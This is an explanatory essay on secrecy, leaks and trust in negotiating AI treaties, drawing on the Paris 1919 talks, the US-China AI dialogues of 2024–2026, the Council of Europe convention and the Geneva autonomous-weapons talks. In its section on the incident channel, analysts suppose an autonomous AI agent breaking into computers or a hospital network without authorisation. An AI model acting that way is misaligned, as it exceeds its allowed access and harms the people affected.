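# Confidential negotiation and trust between states in drafting AI treaties

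## Background: published treaties and private drafts

Confidential drafting means negotiating a treaty text that only the participating governments may see until they agree to release it. States ordinarily write treaties this way, and have done so for peace settlements, arms limits and trade agreements. A treaty limiting artificial intelligence (AI), for instance by capping the computing power used to train one system, would probably start the same way. Governments publish most treaties once they have concluded them, but outsiders can seldom read how states agreed on the terms.

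Only a few states host the developers of the most capable AI systems. Keeping a treaty draft private may help those states trust each other, but it may also persuade the states left out that the deal comes at their expense.

### From proposal to treaty

Azaria explains in *Secret Treaties in International Law and the Faith of States* that the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Even a memorandum of understanding can qualify.

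Each delegation usually proposes its own wording, and a chair or a small drafting group merges the proposals into one document. Where delegations disagree, the drafters keep the competing words side by side in square brackets. A clause in an AI treaty might read, "Each party [shall] [should] notify the others before training a system above the threshold." "Shall" would make notification a duty, while "should" would only recommend it. Negotiators then trade, often conceding on one article to gain on another, until they have a consolidated draft, which is a single text with few or no brackets. Many treat every concession as provisional until they have agreed on the whole text, so they may withdraw an offer weeks after making it.

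Signature comes next, but for most major treaties a state is not bound by the terms until it ratifies them. Ratification is the state's formal confirmation, and in many countries it needs a vote of the legislature. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, or on whatever other condition the text sets. Legislators need to read the text before they vote, so the final wording is normally public by then. The international duty to publish begins only after the treaty enters into force, when, as Azaria notes, states must send it to the United Nations (UN) for registration. This duty does not cover the earlier drafts with bracketed text.

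Governments negotiating a treaty can keep four things private. The first is the existence of the negotiations. In a talk summarised in the Fletcher Russia and Eurasia Program's *Secrecy and Mediation in the Russo‑Ukrainian War*, Mikhail Troitskiy distinguished fully covert negotiations from "semi-secret" ones, which governments acknowledge while withholding the substance. Second, a government that acknowledges negotiations may still hide its positions. Above all, it may hide its fallback position, meaning the less favourable terms it would accept but has not yet offered, from the other side as well as from the public. Third, the delegations may withhold the draft text, even from states that will later be affected by it. The fourth is the side understanding, a commitment made alongside a treaty but left out of its published text, which can stay secret long after the treaty is public.

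### How publication became the rule

Before and during the First World War, governments often kept entire treaties secret. In the Pact of London of April 1915, Britain and France promised Italy territory from Austria-Hungary in return for entering the war, as Lansing recounts in *The Peace Negotiations* (1921).

The Bolsheviks broke with the practice of secret treaties in November 1917, about two weeks after taking power in Russia. In *Publication of the Secret Treaties*, Trotsky (1917), the commissar for foreign affairs, announced that the new government would print its predecessors' diplomatic papers. He argued that a propertied minority used secret diplomacy to deceive the majority. He also wanted to get Russia out of the war, so he combined the announcement with an offer of an immediate armistice and declared that the agreements no longer bound Russian workers, soldiers and peasants.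 Russia carried out this major early act of treaty transparency without asking its treaty partners.

US President Woodrow Wilson set out his Fourteen Points in January 1918. *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy, treats them as his reply to the Bolsheviks. In *Fourteen Points Speech to Congress*, Wilson (1918) promised that the peace process would be "absolutely open" and permit no secret understandings. His first point called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at".

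Wilson soon qualified his call for covenants "openly arrived at." By June 1918, according to the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), a New Zealand newspaper report, he had told the Senate that negotiators should work without undue publicity and that governments should publish the completed treaties. In *The Special Representative (House) to the Secretary of State*, cabled that October, his envoy Colonel House sent him a commentary by the newspaper editor Frank Cobb and the writer Walter Lippmann. They argued that confidential talks on delicate matters could continue, but that nothing in them would be binding unless it appeared in the published treaty, because nations cannot take on obligations they know nothing about. Wilson (1918), in *Woodrow Wilson to Colonel House*, called this a satisfactory interpretation of the principles. He had thus accepted private bargaining with a public result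 before the peace conference opened.

In *Frank I. Cobb to Colonel House*, Cobb (1918) warned that Wilson should not go to Europe to bargain in person, because a dispute that came to a head in secret "can never be clearly explained to the public".

Wilson went to Paris, where the negotiations became more secretive as they advanced. Lansing, his Secretary of State and a member of the American delegation, describes how the Council of Ten, drawn from five powers, was replaced in late March 1919 by a Council of Four made up of the leaders of the United States, Britain, France and Italy. The Office of the Historian's *Notes of a Meeting Held at President Wilson's House* (1919) record one of the June sessions. Delegates of the smaller allied states, some of which had suffered badly in the war, received only a summary of the treaty the day before the Germans received the full text. Most of Wilson's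 own delegation had to learn about the League of Nations talks from foreigners, who assumed the Americans already knew.

Lansing had reasons to be biased. He had lost the argument over method and resented his exclusion, and he concedes that one of his notes from the time was intemperate. In his favourite example, moreover, publicity turned a misunderstanding into a walkout. Italy wanted the Adriatic port of Fiume, and Lansing blames private interviews for giving the Italian leaders false hope that Wilson would agree. He may be right, but those leaders then stirred up public feeling at home, which left them no room to retreat, and the break came on 23 April, when Wilson bypassed them and published his position. The Italian premier left for Rome the next day.

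The settlement over Shantung, a Chinese province where Germany had held territory and economic rights, is better evidence for his case. Japan obtained those rights in the treaty and promised orally to restore certain rights of sovereignty to China. According to Lansing, nobody confirmed the promise in writing or in a formal public declaration, so China, the state with the most at stake, had no text to hold Japan to.

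After the First World War, reformers tried to make the norm law. Under Article 18 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, a treaty did not bind members until they had registered it. An editorial comment, *Registration of Treaties of the United States*, identifies two aims: to deny secret agreements legal force and to make reliable texts of binding treaties public. The UN Charter kept the registration requirement but softened the penalty. Under Article 102, members must register every treaty "as soon as possible", and a party to an unregistered treaty may not invoke it before a UN organ.

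An unregistered treaty is still binding. In a 1994 case between Qatar and Bahrain, the International Court of Justice held that registering an agreement late, or not at all, does not affect its validity. Azaria adds that a state wronged by the breach of a secret treaty can still lawfully retaliate or go to a tribunal outside the UN system, though the proceedings might expose the secret. More important for drafters, an unpublished agreement between the parties about what a treaty means can guide how lawyers interpret the public text. For example, two states could publish a limit on "advanced chips" but keep the list of those chips secret.

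Secret treaties persisted even in liberal democracies, as Donaldson traces in *The Survival of the Secret Treaty*, so practice did not move steadily towards openness. Deeks writes in *Introduction to the Symposium on Megan Donaldson* that France, Britain and the United States embraced the publication norm while resisting its application. According to *The Substance of Secret Agreements and the Role of Government Lawyers*, government lawyers pressed for registration and also drafted the means of avoiding it. Publication is the rule for finished treaties, with exceptions that states have protected, but there has never been such a rule for drafts.

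### Trust, private information and the security dilemma

Trust between states is one state's estimate of the probability that another prefers keeping an agreement to exploiting it, and it does not require warmth. If a government thinks there is a 70 percent chance that its rival would rather honour a cap on AI training than secretly exceed it, its trust in that rival is 0.7.

Whether 0.7 is enough depends on the stakes. Call the probability *p*. Suppose a treaty that both sides keep is worth *g* to a state, a betrayal costs it *l*, and having no treaty counts as zero. Signing pays when *p* × *g* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *l*, which works out as

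*p* > *l* / (*g* + *l*).

If a state would lose three times as much from betrayal as it would gain from a working treaty, it needs trust above 0.75 to sign. This calculation is crude, partly because it ignores inspections, which could catch a breach early and so reduce the loss, *l*. But it shows why unequal states may judge the same draft differently. A state that could never catch up after a rival's breach has a larger *l* and needs more trust before it signs.

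Private information is what one state knows and the other cannot easily check. For example, only a government itself may know how close its laboratories are to building a system that the treaty would forbid. It might understate its progress to escape a limit, or overstate it to get better terms for stopping. The other side knows about these motives and so discounts even an honest statement. Negotiating in private does not by itself solve the problem, because a claim that nobody can check in public is usually just as hard to check in private.

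The security dilemma arises when one state sees another's precautions as threats. If a state moves its largest AI data centre onto a military base to protect it from theft, a rival may conclude that the system inside is a weapon. The rival then takes precautions too, and both end up less safe, even though neither wanted a contest. Secrecy about a treaty can contribute to the same reaction in states that know about the talks but cannot see the terms.

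### Three questions about privacy

Arguments about secret diplomacy tend to conflate three questions: whether privacy helps states reach agreement, whether it makes them trust each other more, and how it affects the trust of those it excludes. These questions can have different answers in the same negotiation.

The argument that privacy helps states reach agreement is old. In a review of the theory, *Back Channel Negotiation* (Wanis-St. John, 2016) cites Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist scholar of international politics, who attacked the "vice of publicity". Morgenthau argued that diplomats with an audience make absolute declarations they cannot back down from, and the talks decay into propaganda. The book also cites the philosopher Sissela Bok, who observed that officials who had to do everything in the open might voice only safe views and skip tentative ideas. Both arguments explain how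 privacy could help, but neither establishes how often private talks succeed. Still, the Italian leaders' predicament over Fiume closely fits Morgenthau's description.

A signed agreement does not show that the signatories trust each other. Troitskiy argued that early, protected meetings can build trust between enemies, but that hidden positions also let each side retreat with little political damage. His example is an exchange that Russia reportedly suggested in 2025, of parts of occupied southern Ukraine for unoccupied land in the Donbas region. Kyiv and its European partners showed interest, but the idea was then dropped. Since Moscow had never made the offer publicly, it faced almost no audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home for publicly backing down. In Paris, an Italian diplomat complained to Lansing that men who sympathised with you in private deserted you in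 company. He had just lost, so his bitterness is weak evidence about the others in the room, but his complaint concerns the negotiators' trust in one another, not the public's trust in them.

Bok argued, in Wanis-St. John's summary, that secrecy separates insiders from outsiders and already implies a possible conflict between them. According to Lansing, secrecy makes outsiders suspicious, suspicion leads to doubt and then distrust, and distrust makes people less frank in turn. The outsiders may well be on a negotiator's own side, as Wilson's colleagues were. They may also hold a veto. Troitskiy warned that legislators and publics who feel blindsided by a deal may refuse to ratify it, in which case the privacy that produced the agreement has also helped to defeat it. For an AI treaty, the outsiders could include allies, legislatures, the companies whose systems it would limit, and every state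 without such companies.

### Leaks, interceptions and releases

Private drafts do get out, and the manner of their getting out affects who suspects whom.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of draft terms or positions by someone who had access to them. Everyone learns of the leak, usually without learning who was responsible, so suspicion falls on everyone who had a copy. Troitskiy noted that long secrecy also invites strategic leaks of both true and false claims. One common response to leaks is to involve fewer people in the negotiations. For example, complaints about the publicity given to the Council of Ten's proceedings helped bring about the Council of Four, which kept its secrets better, though it also angered more people.

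Interception is the secret reading of another state's negotiating documents or messages. While it stays hidden, the victim suspects nothing and goes on bargaining in good faith against an opponent who may already have read its fallback position. If the victim finds out later, it has to question every concession it made. States with strong cyber capabilities are more likely to be the interceptor than the victim, so weaker states have reason to doubt that a "confidential" draft is equally confidential for everyone.

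An authorised release is publication that the participating governments have agreed to. Outsiders have no leaker to identify, so they ask what the governments left out and whether anyone can still change the terms. The summary given to the smaller allies in Paris was an authorised release, and they found it insulting.

Some disclosures fall between these categories. Trotsky printed the Tsar's treaties and Wilson published his view on Fiume without their partners' consent, but both acted openly and on their governments' authority, so the partners knew whom to blame.

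## The AI talks so far and what was kept private

States have negotiated over AI in three main settings: talks between the United States and China, the drafting of a Council of Europe treaty on human rights, and UN talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons. None has limited how capable an AI system a state or company may build. The three differ widely in how much outsiders could see, and the United States and China, whose companies build the most capable systems, have disclosed the least.

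### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. That month, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), the two countries recognised that they needed formal talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times reports that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency channel between Washington and Beijing. The plan to talk was public from the start, and only the content of the talks would be private.

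US and Chinese officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, behind closed doors. The US delegation came from the White House National Security Council and the State Department, and Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* names Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center as its heads. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials. But the two sides may have differed more in who led than in who came, since Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science ministry and its internet regulator among several supporting agencies.

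Each government published a short summary of the private meeting, called a readout, and China used its readout to object to US restrictions on its AI industry. Two years later, four people who had attended gave the Los Angeles Times a fuller account. They said the Americans arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. The only participant the newspaper names is Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department, so the account may lean towards the American side. The subject of the meeting is also in some doubt, since Brookings describes it as focused on military uses of AI.

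Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024. According to Asia Society, they affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes a much broader promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. A military that used AI to sift radar data for signs of an attack, but left the launch decision to its president, would break only the broader promise. Asia Society, writing before the autumn 2026 talks, counted Lima as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

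The Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed in January 2025. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming team to keep up the dialogue but that they had not seemed very interested.

### From quiet soundings to a dialogue inside the trade talks

The Los Angeles Times attributes Washington's change of mind to Mythos, a model from the US developer Anthropic that people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. In May 2026, just before President Donald Trump's state visit to China, officials told the newspaper about quiet discussions on reviving the emergency channel. A senior official also told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of this kind but had not decided how formal to make it. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington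 think tank, said at the time that almost no US policymakers supported formal AI talks with China. The administration therefore had a domestic reason to keep its discussions with Beijing quiet, but its own officials disclosed them before the leaders met.

Trump and Xi agreed at the May summit to open intergovernmental talks on AI, and the public then learned the details from unnamed sources. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* relayed a Reuters report in which four sources named Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, as the American lead. The White House and the Treasury did not respond to the Examiner's request for comment. On 4 September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) cited two sources for the timing. Those sources were right about Bessent and only a few days off on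 the date, but they disclosed no terms.

The session was part of the trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier, He Lifeng, lead both the trade talks and the AI dialogue, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry added that the two sides had exchanged views on the risks and benefits of AI, but disclosed little else. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the week's exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive in a report that China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), but neither description includes details that an outsider could check.

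The change of negotiators may matter more than the adjectives. Security officials and diplomats ran the 2024 talks, but the people who bargain over tariffs run them now. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesman presented the AI session alongside tariff cuts and a trade council. Either side can now more easily ask for a trade concession in return for one on AI. In Geneva, China had to change the subject to raise export controls, but it now has a regular meeting where they are close to the agenda. The arrangement also suits Beijing's approach as Geopolitechs describes it, which is to treat AI talks much as it once treated climate talks, partly as technical work and partly as support for the wider relationship. Washington treated the earlier round as specialised risk management.

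### Two texts of one September agreement

Xi's state visit to Washington ended on Friday 25 September. The White House released its fact sheet late that night, and Beijing published its own text the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both, so readers can compare them line by line.

The White House called the talks a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the term that Trump had just adopted in place of "artificial intelligence", while Beijing called them a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump wrote online that Xi had seemed to like the new term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House went further in its fact sheet, claiming that the two sides had agreed to use it. Asked about this the next day, the Chinese foreign ministry declined to confirm the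 agreement. It replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and kept writing "artificial intelligence".

The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American wording. Both governments wrote of the "next" exchange, which implies that one had already taken place, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the inaugural talks would be in November. Even outsiders who followed the news closely could therefore be unsure whether the dialogue had begun.

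The texts match on commitments. Both governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for AI incidents, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the same two points. Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained what would be serious enough to trigger the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

The absence of a point about AI from the two documents does not prove that the leaders did not discuss it, because the documents omitted other important subjects too. According to Cooperativa's *China y EE.UU. lograron acuerdo sobre carbón y abrieron canal de diálogo* (2026), a Chilean report, only the Americans mentioned their concerns about rare-earth exports, and only Xinhua mentioned a planned memorandum between the two armed forces on crisis communication. Neither text mentioned Taiwan, one of the two governments'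 sharpest disputes, although Xi had pressed Trump on it.

China also addressed countries that were not part of the dialogue. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and said the UN should have the central role, Yeni Şafak reported. But those countries received only the same brief statements as the public.

Several analysts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, how the incident channel might work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and then assign technical staff to the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to concentrate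 on incidents that injure people or do grave economic damage, and gave the example of an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and said any incident involving nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

Triolo added that the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital network, an honest warning would help Beijing contain it, but would also reveal what American agents can do and how the company lost control of this one. A government that expects its rival to exploit or publish such a report will report late or not at all. So even if the governments agree publicly to create the channel, its most useful part, the content of the warnings, depends on confidentiality.

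### Shenzhen and the agreement nobody wrote down

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent described the dialogue more fully than either government had in September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to compare ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology. The September texts contain neither item. Bessent described both as expectations, not agreements, but the same article summarises the plan as a dialogue that "will share testing methods". He spoke more firmly of the incident channel, and *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes the two countries as already establishing it. Later that month, The Straits Times' *Trump,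 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* more cautiously reported that the two sides had agreed in principle to explore a notification mechanism whose scope remained unclear.

Six days after the speech, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. Existing controls restricted the sale of these chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power on chips in other countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. According to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped tighten the chip limits three days before the presidents met, while he was leading the talks on AI risk.

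Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which it attributes to Xi alone. He said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The only agreement the account lists is to draw up an action plan for the relationship. It does not mention military AI or the chip rule. The foreign and commerce ministries had both publicly opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

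The White House had not yet published a readout when RMF24 ran its Polish report on the meeting, *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026). The American account came from interviews. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails for AI, and that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Its quotations may be translations back into English, because its version of his remark on Chinese demand for farm goods differs from the one in The Straits Times, but the sense is probably right even if the words are not exact. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump also declared in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology, and it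 is hard to say what guardrail would be compatible with that.

Bessent was more specific on 20 November, when he told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Bessent also gave more than one version of the rule. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first applied it to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. These versions would permit different things. If a commander approves an offensive and AI-controlled drones then choose each target, the last version allows it because a human was involved in launching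 the operation. The first version forbids it if choosing a target counts as a military decision. A drafting group would have had to settle which version was meant.

Xi's sentence on human control is consistent with three explanations. China may have agreed in the room and preferred not to publish the agreement. Xi may have expressed a general sentiment that Bessent took as a commitment. Or Bessent may have overstated, for a television audience, what Xi said. A Chinese official could settle the matter by confirming or correcting Bessent's account. For now, as with Japan's oral promise on Shantung in 1919, neither side has a text to hold the other to.

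| | White House, September | Beijing, September | US officials, November | Beijing, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the technology | Super intelligence (SI) | Artificial intelligence (AI) | SI | AI |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | "a new dialogue with China on SI" | Not named |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" | 27 November, reportedly | 27 November, reportedly |
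| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Testing of models before release | Not in the AI passage | Not in the AI passage | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | Not mentioned |
| Military use of AI | Not in the AI passage | Not in the AI passage | Human involvement agreed, according to Bessent | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not in the AI passage | Not in the AI passage | Bessent expects an exchange of practices | Xi urges it |

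The exchange that both governments had promised for November was separate from the presidents' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gave 27 November as the date both sides had confirmed. Their teams had been meeting in person and online, within the trade consultations, to settle the agenda, the topics and who would attend. UDN was describing a plan, so its report is not evidence that the session took place. The Straits Times expected the two presidents to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

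Analysts had modest expectations for the November exchange. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic goal was for each side to explain how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Outsiders would know whether the negotiators had achieved this only if one of the governments chose to tell them.

### How each side describes the capability gap

The capability gap is the difference between states in the technology a treaty would limit and in their means of watching or spying on each other. American and Chinese officials broadly agree that the United States is ahead in AI, but they disagree about what that should mean for a treaty.

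Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, similarly said that Washington seems to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, also rejected three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia as neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller. If the Chinese government reasons this way about warheads, it could easily reason the same way about AI and delay limits until it has caught up.

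American officials have the opposite worry. The Los Angeles Times reports that they see a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind to secure easier terms and larger concessions. Its examples are China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the cybersecurity talks under President Barack Obama, which produced agreements that Washington now believes disadvantaged American companies. These examples are better evidence that Washington regrets the agreements than that China was deceptive. China was far poorer than the United States when it joined the WTO in 2001, and a country can win concessions by truthfully saying it is behind.

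Whether a limit on computing power favours the leader or the follower depends on its form. Suppose American developers train their largest systems with 100 units of computing power and Chinese developers with 30. If a treaty forbids anyone to exceed 100, the Americans cannot go further but the Chinese can catch up, so Washington would have reason to object that the treaty gives away its lead. If the treaty instead freezes each country at its present level, the Chinese stay at 30 for as long as it lasts, and Beijing would have reason to object that it is locked into second place.

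The two governments made almost exactly these accusations about a single proposal in September 2026. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had called for stricter regulation of frontier AI and argued that this would require the two countries to cooperate. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as fearmongering meant to give the United States an advantage. Both governments soon softened their tone.

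It is harder to tell how far behind China is and whether it is trying to catch up. Remler said that leaders of top Chinese laboratories had complained openly about their lack of computing power, and that some had said they might never catch their American competitors. Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", though he was defending chip controls at the time and had an interest in saying so. Company valuations also suggest a large gap. The Los Angeles Times put the value of OpenAI, a leading US developer, at close to $800 billion in May 2026, against about $20 billion for leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said, however, that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

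Accounts of China's aims in AI differ. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that the United States is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task a person can, while China concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing and the rest of its economy. Sullivan broadly accepted this, and thought it explained why the Chinese had found the American warnings abstract. Remler disagreed, and thought China had fallen behind and was presenting the result as a choice. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, described Americans who wonder whether China's talk of applications is a "fake out" to hide an AGI programme.

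A White House memo of April 2026 added another reason for suspicion by accusing Chinese actors of large-scale campaigns to "distill" American systems, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. The memo did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. If distillation works well enough, a country short of chips can still close much of the gap in AI capability.

Given these suspicions, a Chinese negotiator who pleads weakness will sound as if he is asking for a concession. When an American says that a limit is meant only for safety, the Chinese can point to what his colleagues say in public. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent called the US laboratories' lead "our shield" against foreign AI. Trump said the same day that "whoever wins SI wins". After such statements, listeners in Beijing can reasonably doubt that the US government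 would accept any limit that ended its lead.

### The Council of Europe's closed drafting group

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, drafted the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on AI requires states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they or their companies use the technology. The organisation's Committee on Artificial Intelligence began work in 2022, and several non-members took part, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel.

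In January 2023 Euractiv, a Brussels news outlet, reported that the committee had moved the drafting into a group that only potential parties to the treaty could attend. According to Euractiv, the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to anyone not representing a government. Civil society organisations protested that the decision broke with the Council of Europe's standards of openness. They kept their observer seats in the full committee and could comment on the text there, but they could not attend the drafting sessions.

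The committee nevertheless published several drafts while the talks went on, starting with a revised "zero draft" in February 2023 and a consolidated working draft that July. This fits the American reason, because a consolidated draft does not show which delegation asked for each exemption, as an observer in the drafting room would learn. The committee could therefore publish the text and still protect the states behind the exemptions.

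That protection was incomplete. The hardest question was whether the treaty should bind private companies as well as public authorities, and the draft the committee published in December 2023 set out competing options. By then, journalists had reported that the United States wanted to leave companies out unless a state chose to include them. The final text requires each state to address the risks from private companies, but lets it choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to them or take other measures. Civil society groups criticised this as too weak, and because they had seen the earlier options, they could say exactly what the negotiators had given up.

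The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September, when the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed. It enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council members.

### The rolling text on autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons are more open. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Both the United States and China are parties to it. Since 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts has met in Geneva to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaign groups may attend and speak at its formal sessions. In 2023 the parties told the group to draw up the elements of a possible instrument by consensus,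 without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The group must report to the Review Conference due in November 2026.

The group works from a "rolling text", a single document in which the chair sets out possible elements, such as a definition of the weapons and a list of prohibitions. The chair circulates it to everyone, and delegations and observers respond in the session or in writing. The chair then circulates a revised version for another round of comments. Anyone can compare two versions to see which words changed, and the public statements often show who wanted the change.

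Governments can tolerate this openness for two reasons. The text is the chair's, so a state can leave a sentence unchallenged for months without having accepted it. The text also records what states ask for in public, while each state keeps its fallback position private and can still bargain over it informally. Consensus also gives every party a veto, so a state that dislikes the direction of the text can wait until the end to object. This openness lets outsiders see where the talks stand but does little to bring the parties closer to agreement.

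Negotiating a written text forces delegations to be precise. Recent versions of the rolling text have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and delegations have argued over nearly every word of that phrase, including whether judgement is enough without control and whether the context can excuse a commander who never sees the target. Bessent's account of Shenzhen uses only the word "involved" to address the same issue.

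## Deciding whether to bargain in private

In Geneva, delegations debate human control of weapons in front of observers, while Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in private. Whether open or private talks are more likely to produce a treaty depends largely on how people at home would react to seeing the negotiations.

### Why a watched negotiator holds out

In *Open-door or closed-door?*, Stasavage (2004) uses game theory to model the choice between bargaining in public and in private. Each player in the model does what serves its own interests, given what it expects the others to do. The players are negotiators and the constituents they bargain for, who may be voters, a legislature or a ruling party. Constituents cannot see what their negotiator wants. They also tend to know less than the negotiator about the other side and the technology, so they cannot easily tell a good compromise from a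 surrender.

Suppose an American negotiator could accept a cap on the size of AI training runs in return for inspections of Chinese data centres. She knows from classified reports that the inspections would help her country more than the cap would hurt it, but her constituents have not read those reports. If they watch her accept the cap, they may conclude that she is weak, since a weak negotiator would accept it too. Refusing is the safer way to look loyal. This is posturing, which means taking a harder position than one otherwise would to impress an audience at home. The Chinese negotiator has an audience too, and if both posture, they may miss a deal that both wanted.

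A hypothetical example shows how privacy can change whether a negotiator accepts a deal. Suppose the deal is worth 5 to the American negotiator and no deal is worth 0. If her constituents see each concession as she makes it, critics can attack the cap before she has won anything for it, and the damage to her reputation is 7. If they see only the finished treaty, the damage is 2, because the cap appears next to the inspections and nobody can tell who gave way first. She would therefore refuse the deal in an open meeting, where she would end up with 5 − 7 = −2, but accept the same terms in a closed one, where she would get 5 − 2 = 3.

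She also has to allow for leaks. If *q* is the chance that someone discloses her concessions during the talks, her expected loss is 2 + 5*q*, and she accepts only if *q* is below 0.6. Above that, she will posture in private as well.

Stasavage derived four hypotheses about the relative benefits of public and private talks and which players prefer each. The reasoning above supports four similar expectations. Negotiators take harder positions in public talks, which therefore break down more often. In private talks, they find it easier to follow their own wishes instead of their constituents'. Constituents who doubt their negotiator want public talks, while those who trust her can accept private ones. Negotiators usually prefer private talks, unless they benefit from looking tough.

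Stasavage found support for his hypotheses in two disputes over whether proceedings should be public, one about eighteenth-century national parliaments and one about the European Union's Council of Ministers. This kind of evidence is better for showing who wanted openness, and why, than for showing how often closed talks succeed.

### What constituents lose when the door closes

The 5 in the example was the deal's value to the negotiator, but her constituents may value the deal quite differently. She might want a diplomatic success before an election, or a later job with a company that the treaty would spare. Bargaining in private protects her equally well from fair and unfair criticism of a compromise.

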